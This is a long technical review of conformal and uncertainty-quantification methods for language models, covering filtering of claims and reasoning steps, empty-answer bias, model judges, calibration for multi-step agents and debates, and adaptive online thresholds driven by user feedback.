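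GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which. For each possible cut-off, the method removes the low-scoring steps and then any step that depends on a removed one. Calibration finds the cut-off at which each solution first breaks the standard, and the quantile and rank proof are the same as before. A step's score can also include the scores of the steps that depend on it. The best version averages the step's own score with the median score of the steps that depend on it.

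The main test used maths problems and GPT-4 solutions from Mohri and Hashimoto's small collection. The method kept close to 80% of the steps at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85% coherent factuality. Filtering each step independently missed the target under the stricter standard. At a 90% target, however, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with independent filtering.

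The shortened solutions were still useful as prompts. GPT got 28% of the problems wrong on its first attempt. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked it to complete solutions filtered at a 95% target, the error rate fell to 10% with coherent filtering but only to 26% with independent filtering. At an 85% target, the rates were 14% and about 19%, respectively. The set of problems is small, so the exact differences are uncertain, but it makes sense that a model can continue a connected argument more easily than one with missing steps.

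The guarantee holds even with a bad dependency graph if people label the shortened solutions directly. A bad graph can still make the filter delete too much, and it matters more when annotators use the graph to save labelling work. GPT-4o had difficulty drawing graphs for long solutions. Graphs for biographies made no sense because facts about a person's life don't generally follow from one another.

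A simpler approach is to keep only the steps before the first doubtful one. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, choose the cut-off with the same add-one rule as conformal abstention. In one example, a person has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model wrote that this makes 104, and the filter kept only the steps before that mistake. Another model then continued from there and correctly got 96.

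With a 5% limit on retained errors, the method kept 97.2% of steps on arithmetic problems and 81.6% on GSM8K's word problems. It kept no steps for 6.4% of the GSM8K solutions. Giving the retained steps to another model led to more correct final answers than the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, by up to 5.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse on both datasets, possibly because it tended to repeat the mistakes of the Llama model that had written the original solutions.

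### Empty answers count as correct

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so every method of this kind can meet its target by deleting everything. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters. They gave models a reference text with each question and tested the filter on biographies, maths problems and search questions. They scored the claims with models from four families, ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters.

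At strict targets, the filter left many answers empty and kept few true claims with every scoring rule tested. The usual measure of factuality hides this because it counts empty answers as factual, just as coverage hid the problem with sets that contained "everything else". If 90% of answers count as factual and 60% are empty, only 75% of the non-empty answers are free of false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the share of answers that aren't empty and the factuality of those answers alone.

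They also measure how often a filtered answer still contains enough information to answer the question. The figure is higher when they count only cases where the original answer was sufficient, and they take this as evidence that filtering largely preserves useful content. But the second figure can never be lower than the first, because their formula divides the same number of successes by a smaller number of cases. The gap between the second figure and 100% is the relevant measure, since it gives the share of sufficient answers that filtering made insufficient.

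Larger models weren't reliably better at scoring claims. In the Llama family, scores improved with size, but Qwen3's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes did better than larger ones. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss had no consistent advantage over the 20-billion one. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat the language models. Chen and colleagues say this small model needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b. Their estimates imply about 29 times less per call, but the ratio would exceed 100 if the larger model were asked five times per claim, as it was in some tests.

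### Claims from another model and planted errors

The guarantee requires calibration answers from the system that the operator will use. Chen and colleagues broke this condition by calibrating on Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 labelled GPT-4 answers per dataset and then filtering answers from small open models. Factuality often fell below the target, especially at strict targets and on maths. Some scoring rules seemed robust with Qwen3-4B, but they kept far fewer true claims, and they failed with Llama 3.2 3B.

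This comparison changed more than the model. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas GPT-5-nano labelled the test claims, and GPT-4 answered without a reference text. With only 50 calibration answers, coverage at a 90% target also varies by about four points from one calibration set to another, even when nothing else changes. The results show that using someone else's calibration set is unsafe, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from switching models.

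In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible falsehoods written by GPT-5-nano. They kept only falsehoods that the model classed as ones it could have produced itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of falsehoods rose. On maths problems, it fell quickly even at 10%, since changing a single number can make a step false without making it look suspicious.

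Part of this drop would occur even if the planted falsehoods were no harder to detect than ordinary ones. Suppose each false claim has a 5% chance of scoring above the cut-off, independently of the others. An answer with two false claims then fails about 10% of the time, and an answer with five fails about 23% of the time. A cut-off that is just strict enough for answers with few false claims is therefore too lenient for answers with more.

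Planting false claims in the calibration answers raised the cut-off and, with enough of them, restored the guarantee. When 25% of the test claims had been replaced with false ones, planting 10% in the calibration set left factuality below the target, but planting 25% was enough. That also left many more answers empty, most noticeably in maths, and an operator would need to know the right percentage in advance. These planted errors are a deliberately severe test, so failures should be smaller in ordinary use unless someone is trying to mislead the system.

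### When another model decides what is true

All these guarantees depend on how the calibration claims were labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their proof works with any definition of support, including the verdicts of an automated fact-checker. If a model supplies the labels, a 90% guarantee means the model would label no claim false in at least 90% of the shortened answers. Those answers could still contain claims that a person would label false.

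Studies also differ in which claims they accept. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective claims but rejected unverifiable ones. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which uses questions that require several documents, accepts a claim only if an automatic verifier labels it "supported". For example, a sentence praising an athlete's determination could pass the first rule but fail the second. In Cherian and colleagues' medical tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged its own claims against reference answers partly written by other language models.

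Human labels are also imperfect. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from the biographies. GPT-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model was about as reliable as one student. But if two people disagree on 27% of claims, a 95% target means little unless the operator specifies whose labels it refers to.

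Random labelling errors usually make the filter too strict. Suppose an answer has nine true claims and one false one, and the judge mislabels each claim with probability 10%. The judge has a 61% chance of marking at least one true claim as false, which can only raise the answer's cut-off, but only a 10% chance of marking the false claim as true, which would lower it. Some of the empty answers in the audit may therefore come from labelling errors. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments on a very small sample of 40 claims and found that GPT-4o was stricter in most of the disagreements.

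*SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern in a related task, in which a model chooses the better of two responses and abstains when it is unsure. Randomly reversing up to 20% of the calibration labels never pushed the error rate above its 10% limit, but at 20% many versions of the system abstained almost every time, because reversed labels make correct choices look wrong. If 5% of accepted choices are wrong and 20% of the labels are reversed, then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of the choices appear wrong, so the system can't accept them and meet the limit.

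Errors that the judge shares with the answering model are more dangerous. A false claim that the model repeats in every sample gets a high score. If the judge also accepts the claim, calibration counts it as true, and the filter keeps it in new answers. Giving the judge a reliable reference text should reduce this problem. Cheung and colleagues say that their method controls agreement with fixed annotation rules, and that biased labels make the certificate less meaningful. The certificate's meaning also changes if a provider updates the judge.

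An operator who knows how often a judge errs can correct for those errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) is about making corrected estimates from noisy model judges with few human labels. Suppose, as a simple example, that people check a sample of filtered answers and find that the judge approves 98% of those without a false claim and 60% of those with one. If the judge approves 90% of all filtered answers, the share without a false claim is (0.90 − 0.60)/(0.98 − 0.60), or about 79%.

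This estimate is sensitive to the judge's error rates. If the judge actually approves 70% of the flawed answers, the result is about 71%. Flawed answers are also the minority, so a sample of 300 might contain only 60 from which to estimate that rate.

An error limit calculated directly from people's labels on a random sample of filtered answers, as for abstention, is safer than one that relies on the judge. The labelers should also count the empty answers, since otherwise an operator could improve the result by deleting more text.

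## Agents and conversations over many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the results, and often exchanges messages with a user. The sequence of steps, tool results and messages is called its trajectory.

The steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable. An agent's action at step 10 depends on its first nine outputs, the tool results, and the user's replies to its messages. If an airline agent opens the wrong booking at step 2, its later steps all concern the wrong flight. The growing context can also shift the model's scores, much as a new prompt does.

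An operator could still pick one random step from each old trajectory, calibrate on those, and get a valid guarantee for a random step of a new trajectory. But users care whether the whole task succeeds, and the success rate for single steps doesn't determine how often that happens.

### From steps to whole tasks

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an example in which one fair coin flip determines whether each of an agent's two steps succeeds. In the first version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In the second, step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the agent completes the task half the time in the first version and never in the second.

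The range of possible completion rates is just as wide for longer tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes about 36% of its tasks (0.95^20). If all the failures fall in the same runs, it completes 95%. If every failure falls in a different run, it completes none, because 20 steps that each fail in a separate 5% of runs account for all the runs.

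Without any assumption about how failures are linked, the guaranteed success rate is one minus the sum of the steps' failure rates, or zero in this case. To guarantee 90%, the failure rates of the 20 steps must add up to no more than 10%, so if the steps are equally reliable, each needs a success rate of at least 99.5%.

Multiplying step probabilities gives the correct probability that every step succeeds if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. This can differ from the step's overall success rate. Lin and colleagues show that the difference is ρ√(p(1 − p))√((1 − R)/R), where p is the step's overall success rate, R is the probability that every earlier step succeeded, and ρ is the correlation between the step's success and the success of all earlier steps. With p at 0.95 and ρ at 0.1, a step that follows only successful steps succeeds 97.2%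 of the time if R is 0.5 and 99.4% of the time if R is 0.2. Even a weak correlation therefore matters in long tasks, where few runs reach the later steps without a failure.

Early mistakes usually make later ones more likely, which concentrates the failures in fewer runs. Multiplying the step success rates therefore underestimates the share of runs with no mistakes. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, where a built-in planner can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the step success rates was 49.0% after 20 steps, but 62.2% of runs had no wrong step. After 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%.

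The product of an agent's stated confidences can also easily overstate the chance that every step is correct, because overconfidence at each step compounds. When models answered four unrelated questions in a row, calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 for all four together. In the one setting where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence shifted the product by about 47 percentage points, while the link between errors shifted it by only about 5.

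These calculations also assume that one failed step ruins the task, but real agents can retry a search or correct a form. One could count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. The coin example then no longer works, but nobody can observe during the task whether a step meets this definition.

### Stated confidence during a task

A more direct approach is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this with four models. Two answered 300 questions from HotpotQA by searching for articles, with a limit of six steps. The other two did household tasks in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps.

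For runs that reached the same step, the table compares the average stated probability with the share that eventually succeeded. A positive gap means overconfidence. In ALFWorld, "early" and "late" are the first and last ten steps.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 points | +28.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 points | +60.8 points |
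| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 points | +42.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 points | +83.2 points |

All four models were overconfident late in their tasks, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 statements. Pooling the steps can hide this overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B had a pooled calibration error of 0.125, but its stated probability was 16.6 points too low at step 1 and 32.0 points too high at step 6. Recalibrating on all steps together cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

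Much of the late gap probably arises because successful runs tend to finish early. Qwen3.5-9B took an average of 16.3 steps on the easiest kind of household task and completed 96.7% of them, but averaged 46.1 steps on the hardest kind and completed 13.5%. An agent that stated the same probability of success throughout would become overconfident in later steps because most of the runs still going would end in failure.

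For the same reason, the step number is a useful predictor by itself. Lin and colleagues fitted a baseline forecast that used only the number of steps taken. In ALFWorld, this forecast had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 0.768 for Llama's. The models' stated probabilities had AUROCs of 0.533 for Qwen and 0.293 for Llama, so Llama's confidence was worse than chance at telling good runs from bad ones.

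On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked runs better than the baseline did for Gemini, and perhaps slightly better for Qwen2.5-32B. But the stated probabilities had worse Brier scores than the baseline for all four models. The long runs all come from small open models, so a leading model may do better on long runs. Still, before relying on an agent's confidence, an operator should check whether it adds any information beyond the step count.

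Confidence in individual actions gave little warning either. The first wrong step in ALFWorld came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both models' confidence in that action averaged about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but it completed the task in no more than 10% of them. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps lost in recovering. Task difficulty could also be part of the explanation, since harder tasks produce both more mistakes and more failures.

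### Signals from the whole trajectory

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, looked for warning signs in agents that talk to users. They tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. They averaged token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence over each agent's turns.

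The AUROCs for separating failures from successes ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and many were close to chance. The highest came from GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom tasks. Kimi-K2.5 completed 96.5% of the 114 telecom tasks, so its results there depend on only four failures.

Averaging over turns works poorly for conversations because it doesn't account for what the agent learns. If an agent is unsure which booking a customer means and asks, the reply can resolve that uncertainty, but the average still includes it. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed conversations than of successful ones. Oh and colleagues also found that the agents' models were bad at predicting customers' messages, giving them very different probabilities from those given by the model that wrote them.

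A wider test found stronger signals, but none worked on every set of tasks. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on three sets of τ²-bench tasks and on BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tool use. In one method, the agent's model read the transcript up to the agent's last action and estimated the probability that the task had succeeded. This method's AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4, but from 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks.

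Another method ran each task three more times and used a judge model to check whether the runs had reached the same outcome. Its AUROC was as high as 0.87 for one model on airline tasks, but only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 11% of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other.

Token probabilities were the least dependable. For one model on telecom tasks, using the first turn's probability instead of the average over turns lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.23. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so small differences there mean little.

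Repeating a task is often impossible outside a benchmark. Lin and colleagues point out that a second run can change the environment being measured, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. These scores also come after the agent's last action, when it may be too late to intervene. Even a well-calibrated early warning wouldn't settle whether to interrupt the agent, because that also depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. Sending an email to the wrong person is harder to undo than opening the wrong file, even if the two tasks are equally likely to fail.

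### Uncertainty that a question can remove

Agents can also ask questions when they are unsure. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that this undermines the usual distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing could reduce.

Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The question has several correct answers, however much the agent knows about films, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the agent decides not to ask, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again.

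The definitions conflict even without a conversation. In another example from Kirchhof and colleagues, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one in which an event always happens and one in which it never does. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree. These two disagree completely, so the uncertainty is maximal. Another school measures it by how many models remain plausible, and since only two do, the uncertainty is close to zero. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the estimates were measuring nearly the same thing.

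They concede that the two terms still convey what a method is for, and that the distinction helps during training, for example when choosing which new examples to label. They would rather have agents explain their uncertainty in words, but agree that a number is better when another program has to compare it with a cut-off.

One could keep the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty by first specifying what the agent may do. If it can ask one question, the uncertainty that would remain after the best question is irreducible for that agent. This seems workable, but the label then depends on the agent's options and not only on the data, which is their main point. An error guarantee doesn't need the label, but it does depend on which questions the agent asks and how users answer them.

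Calibration is harder when a model asks questions, because there are so many possible conversations. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) built a system that asks the question expected to leave the smallest conformal answer set. In one application, a model playing a doctor questions a model playing a patient.

Ideally, the coverage guarantee would hold for the exact questions and answers so far. But if the doctor can choose among 20 questions and has asked five, there are 3.2 million (20^5) possible sequences of questions, even before counting the answers. Chan and colleagues therefore compute one threshold for each number of questions asked, which guarantees coverage only on average over conversations of that length.

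The questions in the calibration conversations are either chosen at random or generated by prompting a model. In use, the system chooses its questions by a different rule, so its conversations are not exchangeable with the calibration ones and, strictly speaking, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### One task as one case

The main fix is to treat each complete task or conversation as a single case. The steps within it can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the cases are exchangeable.

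Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model proposes several next actions and assigns each a probability. The robot uses these probabilities to build a conformal set of actions. If the set contains one action, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. Each calibration task gets one score, the highest nonconformity score that the correct action received at any step. If the correct actions in a three-step task scored 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the task's score is 0.7.

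With 19 calibration tasks and a 90% target, the threshold is again the 18th smallest score. By the rank proof, a new task's worst score is at or below this threshold with probability at least 90%. When it is, the set contains the correct action at every step. The guarantee doesn't require knowing how the errors are linked or a 99.5% success rate at each step. However, longer tasks have more chances to produce a bad score, which raises the threshold and makes the robot ask for help more often.

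The robot's choices affect what it sees next, so a new task may not be obviously comparable with the calibration tasks. The argument works if the calibration tasks follow the correct action at every step. A new task then follows the correct path too, until the first time a set leaves out the correct action, and the guarantee limits how often that happens. The argument also relies on the person choosing correctly when the robot asks.

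In *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) control the share of errors within a conversation. Their small models predict whether a speaker's emotion is about to change, and withhold any prediction whose confidence is below a cut-off. A conversation's loss is the share of issued predictions that are wrong, or zero if the system issues none.

This loss can rise as the cut-off becomes stricter. Suppose a conversation has a correct prediction with 60% confidence and a wrong one with 90%. Both pass a cut-off of 50%, giving a loss of one half, but only the wrong one passes a cut-off of 70%, giving a loss of one. Wen and colleagues replace the loss at each cut-off with the highest loss at that cut-off or any stricter one, so the loss cannot rise as the cut-off becomes stricter. They then choose the cut-off with the same add-one rule as conformal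 abstention, which keeps a new conversation's expected loss within the target.

Wen and colleagues tested two models on two datasets with targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the average loss was within the target in all 12 cases. Much of this success came from withholding predictions. On the dataset MELD with a 10% target, one model issued only about 2% of its possible predictions. In the conversations where it made a prediction, the average loss was 57%, but the overall average was 7.7% because conversations without predictions count as free of errors. On the other dataset, DailyDialog, the same type of model detected 65.6% of emotional changes without the control, but only 6.2% with wrong alarms limited to 10%.

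A better confidence score would allow more predictions within the same limit, but a model's stated confidence may not be a better score. Wen and colleagues asked two language models to make these forecasts. Dropping the least confident forecasts improved Mistral 7B's results in all six tests and worsened Qwen3 14B's in all six.

Treating a conversation as one case also makes data scarce. The usual suggestion of about 1,000 calibration cases then means 1,000 complete tasks with checked results. If each task has 50 steps, someone may have to check 50,000 steps to get the statistical precision of 1,000 cases. MELD's test data contained only 68 usable conversations, and several individual splits exceeded the target even though the average across splits didn't.

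### Choosing when to stop a debate

A system can also have several models discuss a task. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds. In every round, each model read a summary of the others' previous arguments and then gave a probability for each option. The system averaged these probabilities and built a conformal answer set with a separate threshold for each round.

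Agreement among the models was a poor sign of correctness. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 MMLU-Pro test questions, and on 23.9% of those they ended up unanimously backing a wrong answer. With a 95% target, the final answer set contained more than one option in 81.9% of all cases where the models unanimously backed a wrong answer, so the system would have referred those questions to a person. It would also have referred 31.9% of the questions where the models unanimously backed the correct answer.

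A simple rule that accepted any answer with an average probability of at least 95% did about as well as the conformal sets at detecting mistakes. It flagged 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the unanimous correct answers. However, the conformal sets come with a coverage guarantee and give the person a list of candidates.

The guarantee holds for any round chosen in advance. Measured coverage was between 93.0% and 97.6% across rounds and datasets. The guarantee does not hold if the system stops at the first round whose set contains a single answer to save time. If each of the four sets misses the correct answer on a different 5% of questions, a rule that chooses the round based on the sets could miss it on up to 20% of questions. Stopping at a single answer also favours rounds in which the models are confident, even when they are wrong.

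Wang and colleagues don't claim coverage for early stopping and report only its results. On law questions, single-answer sets reached before the last round were right 90.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% for answers accepted as soon as the models agreed. But only about 30 of the 551 law questions produced a single-answer set that early.

An operator can get a guarantee for early stopping by setting a 98.75% target in each round. The four error rates then add up to at most 5%, so coverage is at least 95% whichever round the system picks. The operator can also treat the whole debate as one case and use the correct answer's worst score over the four rounds, as with the robots. Both options make the sets larger, so the system would stop early less often.

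### New policies and the users who react to them

Whole conversations are exchangeable only if the agent follows the same policy in all of them, meaning the same rules for answering, asking and using tools. A new policy can change how users behave. Suppose a support agent mishandles 10% of conversations, and its developer then makes it ask for an order number first. A fifth of users don't have the number and guess, and the agent mishandles 30% of their conversations and still 10% of the rest. The overall error rate rises to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, even though the users and their problems are the same as before.

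Unlike single questions, recorded conversations can't be rerun through a changed system, because nobody knows what the users would have written in response to different messages. Collecting more conversations from the old system wouldn't help, since those would also contain replies to the old system's messages.

Even a new threshold can change an agent's policy. If a stricter threshold makes the agent ask more questions, users will then write different things, and the conversations used to set the threshold will no longer match those that follow. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem because their models make predictions about recorded dialogues, which the predictions can't affect. An assistant that acted on such predictions would face the problem.

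The safest approach is to freeze the whole system, including its thresholds, and test it on new conversations with real users. The number of failures then gives an upper limit on the failure rate, as it does for single answers. This requires no assumptions about the steps, but it requires a reliable way to judge whether each conversation succeeded.

Simulated users make such tests much cheaper, but the resulting limit applies to conversations with the simulator. Bouchard and Chauhan used GPT-4.1-mini to play every τ²-bench customer, and they warn that the simulator may have caused some of the failures and that a different one could change the success rates. Even with real users, a test covers only the policy used in it, so each change of policy requires new conversations unless the operator updates the thresholds during use.

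## Guarantees for a live service with user feedback

An operator who learns whether each answer was right can adjust the threshold while the service is running. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proved that a simple adjustment keeps the long-run error rate near its target for any sequence of cases, exchangeable or not. The result holds even if users react to the changing thresholds, a reaction that would invalidate an ordinary calibration.

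### Adjusting the threshold after every case

Split conformal prediction uses a fixed error target, such as 10%, to pick its threshold from the sorted calibration scores. Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed target with a setting that moves:

1. Start the setting at the target, 0.1.
2. Build the answer set using the threshold for the current setting. A lower setting gives a higher threshold and a larger set. If the setting is below 0, include every possible answer, and if it is above 1, include none.
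3. Find out the correct answer, and record a 1 if the set missed it or a 0 if the set contained it.
4. Subtract this number from 0.1, multiply the result by a step size, and add it to the setting.

With a step size of 0.01, each error lowers the setting by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. The setting therefore returns to its starting point only if exactly one case in ten was an error.

The proof relies on the setting staying in or near the range from 0 to 1. When the setting is below 0, the set contains every answer, so the case is a success and the setting rises. When the setting is above 1, the set is empty, so the case is an error and the setting falls. Each step is at most 0.01, so the setting stays between −0.01 and 1.01.

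After T cases, the setting has moved by 0.01 × (0.1T − number of errors). It started at 0.1, so it can have fallen by at most 0.11 and risen by at most 0.91. The number of errors is therefore at most 11 above 0.1T and at most 91 below it. Gibbs and Candès use the larger number in their bound, which puts the error rate within 91/T of the target, or about 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000. Too many errors are usually worse than too few, and the error rate can exceed the target by at most 1.1 points after 1,000 cases.

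The argument involves no probability, so the bound holds for every sequence. The operator can replace the model or the nonconformity score partway through. However, the method must be able to return a set that can't be wrong. With free-text answers, the "everything else" element can make this possible.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices and on county vote totals from the 2020 US election, using a step size of 0.005. They ordered the counties by time zone, roughly as results arrive on election night. With a fixed threshold, coverage dropped whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90% over moving windows of 300 counties. In the stock test, even the adaptive version's coverage swung much more widely when the score didn't adjust for market volatility.

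### What a long-run average allows

A larger step size makes the bound tighter. With a step size of 1, the number of errors stays within two of the target, so coverage over many cases is almost exactly 90%. But the setting drops by 0.9 after every error, so the service swings between sets that contain every answer and sets that contain very few.

Smaller steps reduce the swings but don't remove them. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) studies a version that adjusts the threshold directly, and proves that with a fixed step size it keeps returning empty or full sets, however long it runs. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold settles at the right value when the cases are independent draws from one source. The long-run bound still holds for arbitrary sequences. With shrinking steps, however, a service that has been running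 for a long time will react slowly to a sudden change.

A service can also make many errors in a row while its average error rate stays within the bound. Suppose a service with a step size of 0.01 receives 900 questions so easy that every set contains the correct answer. The setting climbs from 0.1 to 1.0, and the sets shrink to almost nothing. If hard questions then arrive, the service can miss 112 in a row before the setting falls below 0. The error rate over all 1,012 questions is 11%, well within the bound, but a user who joined when the hard questions arrived would have seen only errors.

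*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm whose long-run coverage matches the target within every group the operator names, even if the groups overlap. Coverage also matches the target among the cases that used any particular threshold, so the algorithm can't reach the target overall by mixing full and empty sets.

In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) extend adaptive conformal inference to handle groups of cases. Each group has its own adjustable number, and a case's threshold is the sum of the numbers for the groups it belongs to. After each case, the algorithm adjusts only the numbers for that case's groups. In their experiments, this algorithm reached the target faster than that of Bastani and colleagues.

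They prove that a group's excess errors grow no faster than the square root of the total number of cases. In practice the growth was much slower, but they couldn't prove a better bound for ordinary yes-or-no groups. The proven bound gives an individual user little protection. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so a user who asks 50 of a service's 10,000 questions could get 50 wrong answers without exceeding the bound.

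### The price of allowing any sequence

Large prediction sets can easily achieve high coverage, so it matters how small the sets can be. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies prediction intervals for a number between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the shortest single interval that, in hindsight, would have reached the coverage target.

If the sequence is exchangeable, an algorithm can get very close to the target with intervals no longer than the benchmark. No algorithm can guarantee this for arbitrary sequences. In a version of Srinivas's example, the target is 50% coverage, and the first half of the numbers all lie between 0 and 0.01. The second half then either spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1 or shrinks to between 0 and 0.0001. The benchmark interval has length at most 0.01 in the first case and at most 0.0001 in the second, because it only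 needs to cover half of the sequence.

An algorithm can't distinguish the two sequences until the halfway point. If it covers at least half of the early numbers, its average length on the shrinking sequence is at least 0.0025, which is 25 times the benchmark. Otherwise, it must cover more than half of the later numbers, which makes its average length on the spreading sequence at least 0.25, again 25 times the benchmark.

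An algorithm can keep its intervals reasonably short on every sequence if it is allowed several times the target number of errors. Srinivas proves that such an algorithm can't also do as well as possible on stable data. If its average interval length is within a fixed factor of the benchmark on every sequence, then on some sequence of independent draws its error rate must exceed the target α by a multiple that grows with log(1/α). The multiple is smaller if the possible interval lengths cover a narrow range.

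This is consistent with the result on shrinking step sizes, which guarantees coverage on arbitrary sequences but doesn't limit the size of the sets on those sequences. The theorem concerns worst cases and intervals of numbers, so it doesn't give a size for a chatbot's answer sets. Still, it gives an operator with mostly stable traffic a reason not to prepare for every conceivable sequence. Ordinary calibration with an alarm for when conditions change may work better.

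### Learning from ratings

Adaptive conformal inference needs the correct answer after every case. Gibbs and Candès leave the problem of correct answers that arrive late open, and most chatbot users never supply one. At best, they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to the response they saw. If the system declines to answer, nobody learns whether its answer would have been right.

User ratings can overstate or understate the error rate. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and users rate half of the wrong answers but only 5% of the correct ones. About 53% of the ratings will be negative. Now suppose everyone leaves a rating, but users notice only 40% of the errors and approve everything else. A system that adjusts itself until 10% of its ratings are negative will have a true error rate of 25%.

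Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, developed a method, ExAUL, that learns when to abstain from ratings alone. The title refers to a class of problems named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks a machine and sees only what that machine pays. Here the "machines" are 1,000 possible cut-offs on a confidence score, each with a weight. For each question, ExAUL does the following:

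1. Draw a cut-off at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Give the model's answer if its confidence score is at or above the cut-off, and otherwise decline.
3. Assign a loss of 0 for a correct answer, about 1 for a wrong one, and slightly more than the error target for declining.
4. Reduce the weights of cut-offs in proportion to their estimated losses.

One rating provides information about many cut-offs. If the score is 0.7 and the system answers, every cut-off up to 0.7 would have led to the same answer, so the rating applies to all of them. If the system declines, it learns only about the cut-offs above 0.7, where it would also have declined. ExAUL divides each loss by approximately the probability of observing it, so that outcomes it rarely observes aren't undercounted.

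The guarantee limits errors, as measured by ratings, among the answers the system gives. It holds even if users choose questions based on the system's past behaviour, as long as they can't predict the current random draw. It also requires a rating for every answer, which real services rarely get.

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on streams of 60,000 questions with a 10% error target. They mixed trivia with Natural Questions, a harder set of questions that people had typed into Google. The table shows the error rate among the answers given for streams with a constant mix.

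| Share from Natural Questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

The misses are compatible with the theorem, because its bound is loose at this length. With 95% probability, the bound limits excess errors to about 5% of all questions. If the system answers half of the questions, the error rate among its answers could still be about 20%.

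Error rates also differed between the two sources, at 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on trivia, whatever the mix. A user who asked only the harder kind of question would therefore have seen up to twice the target error rate, even in streams that met the target overall.

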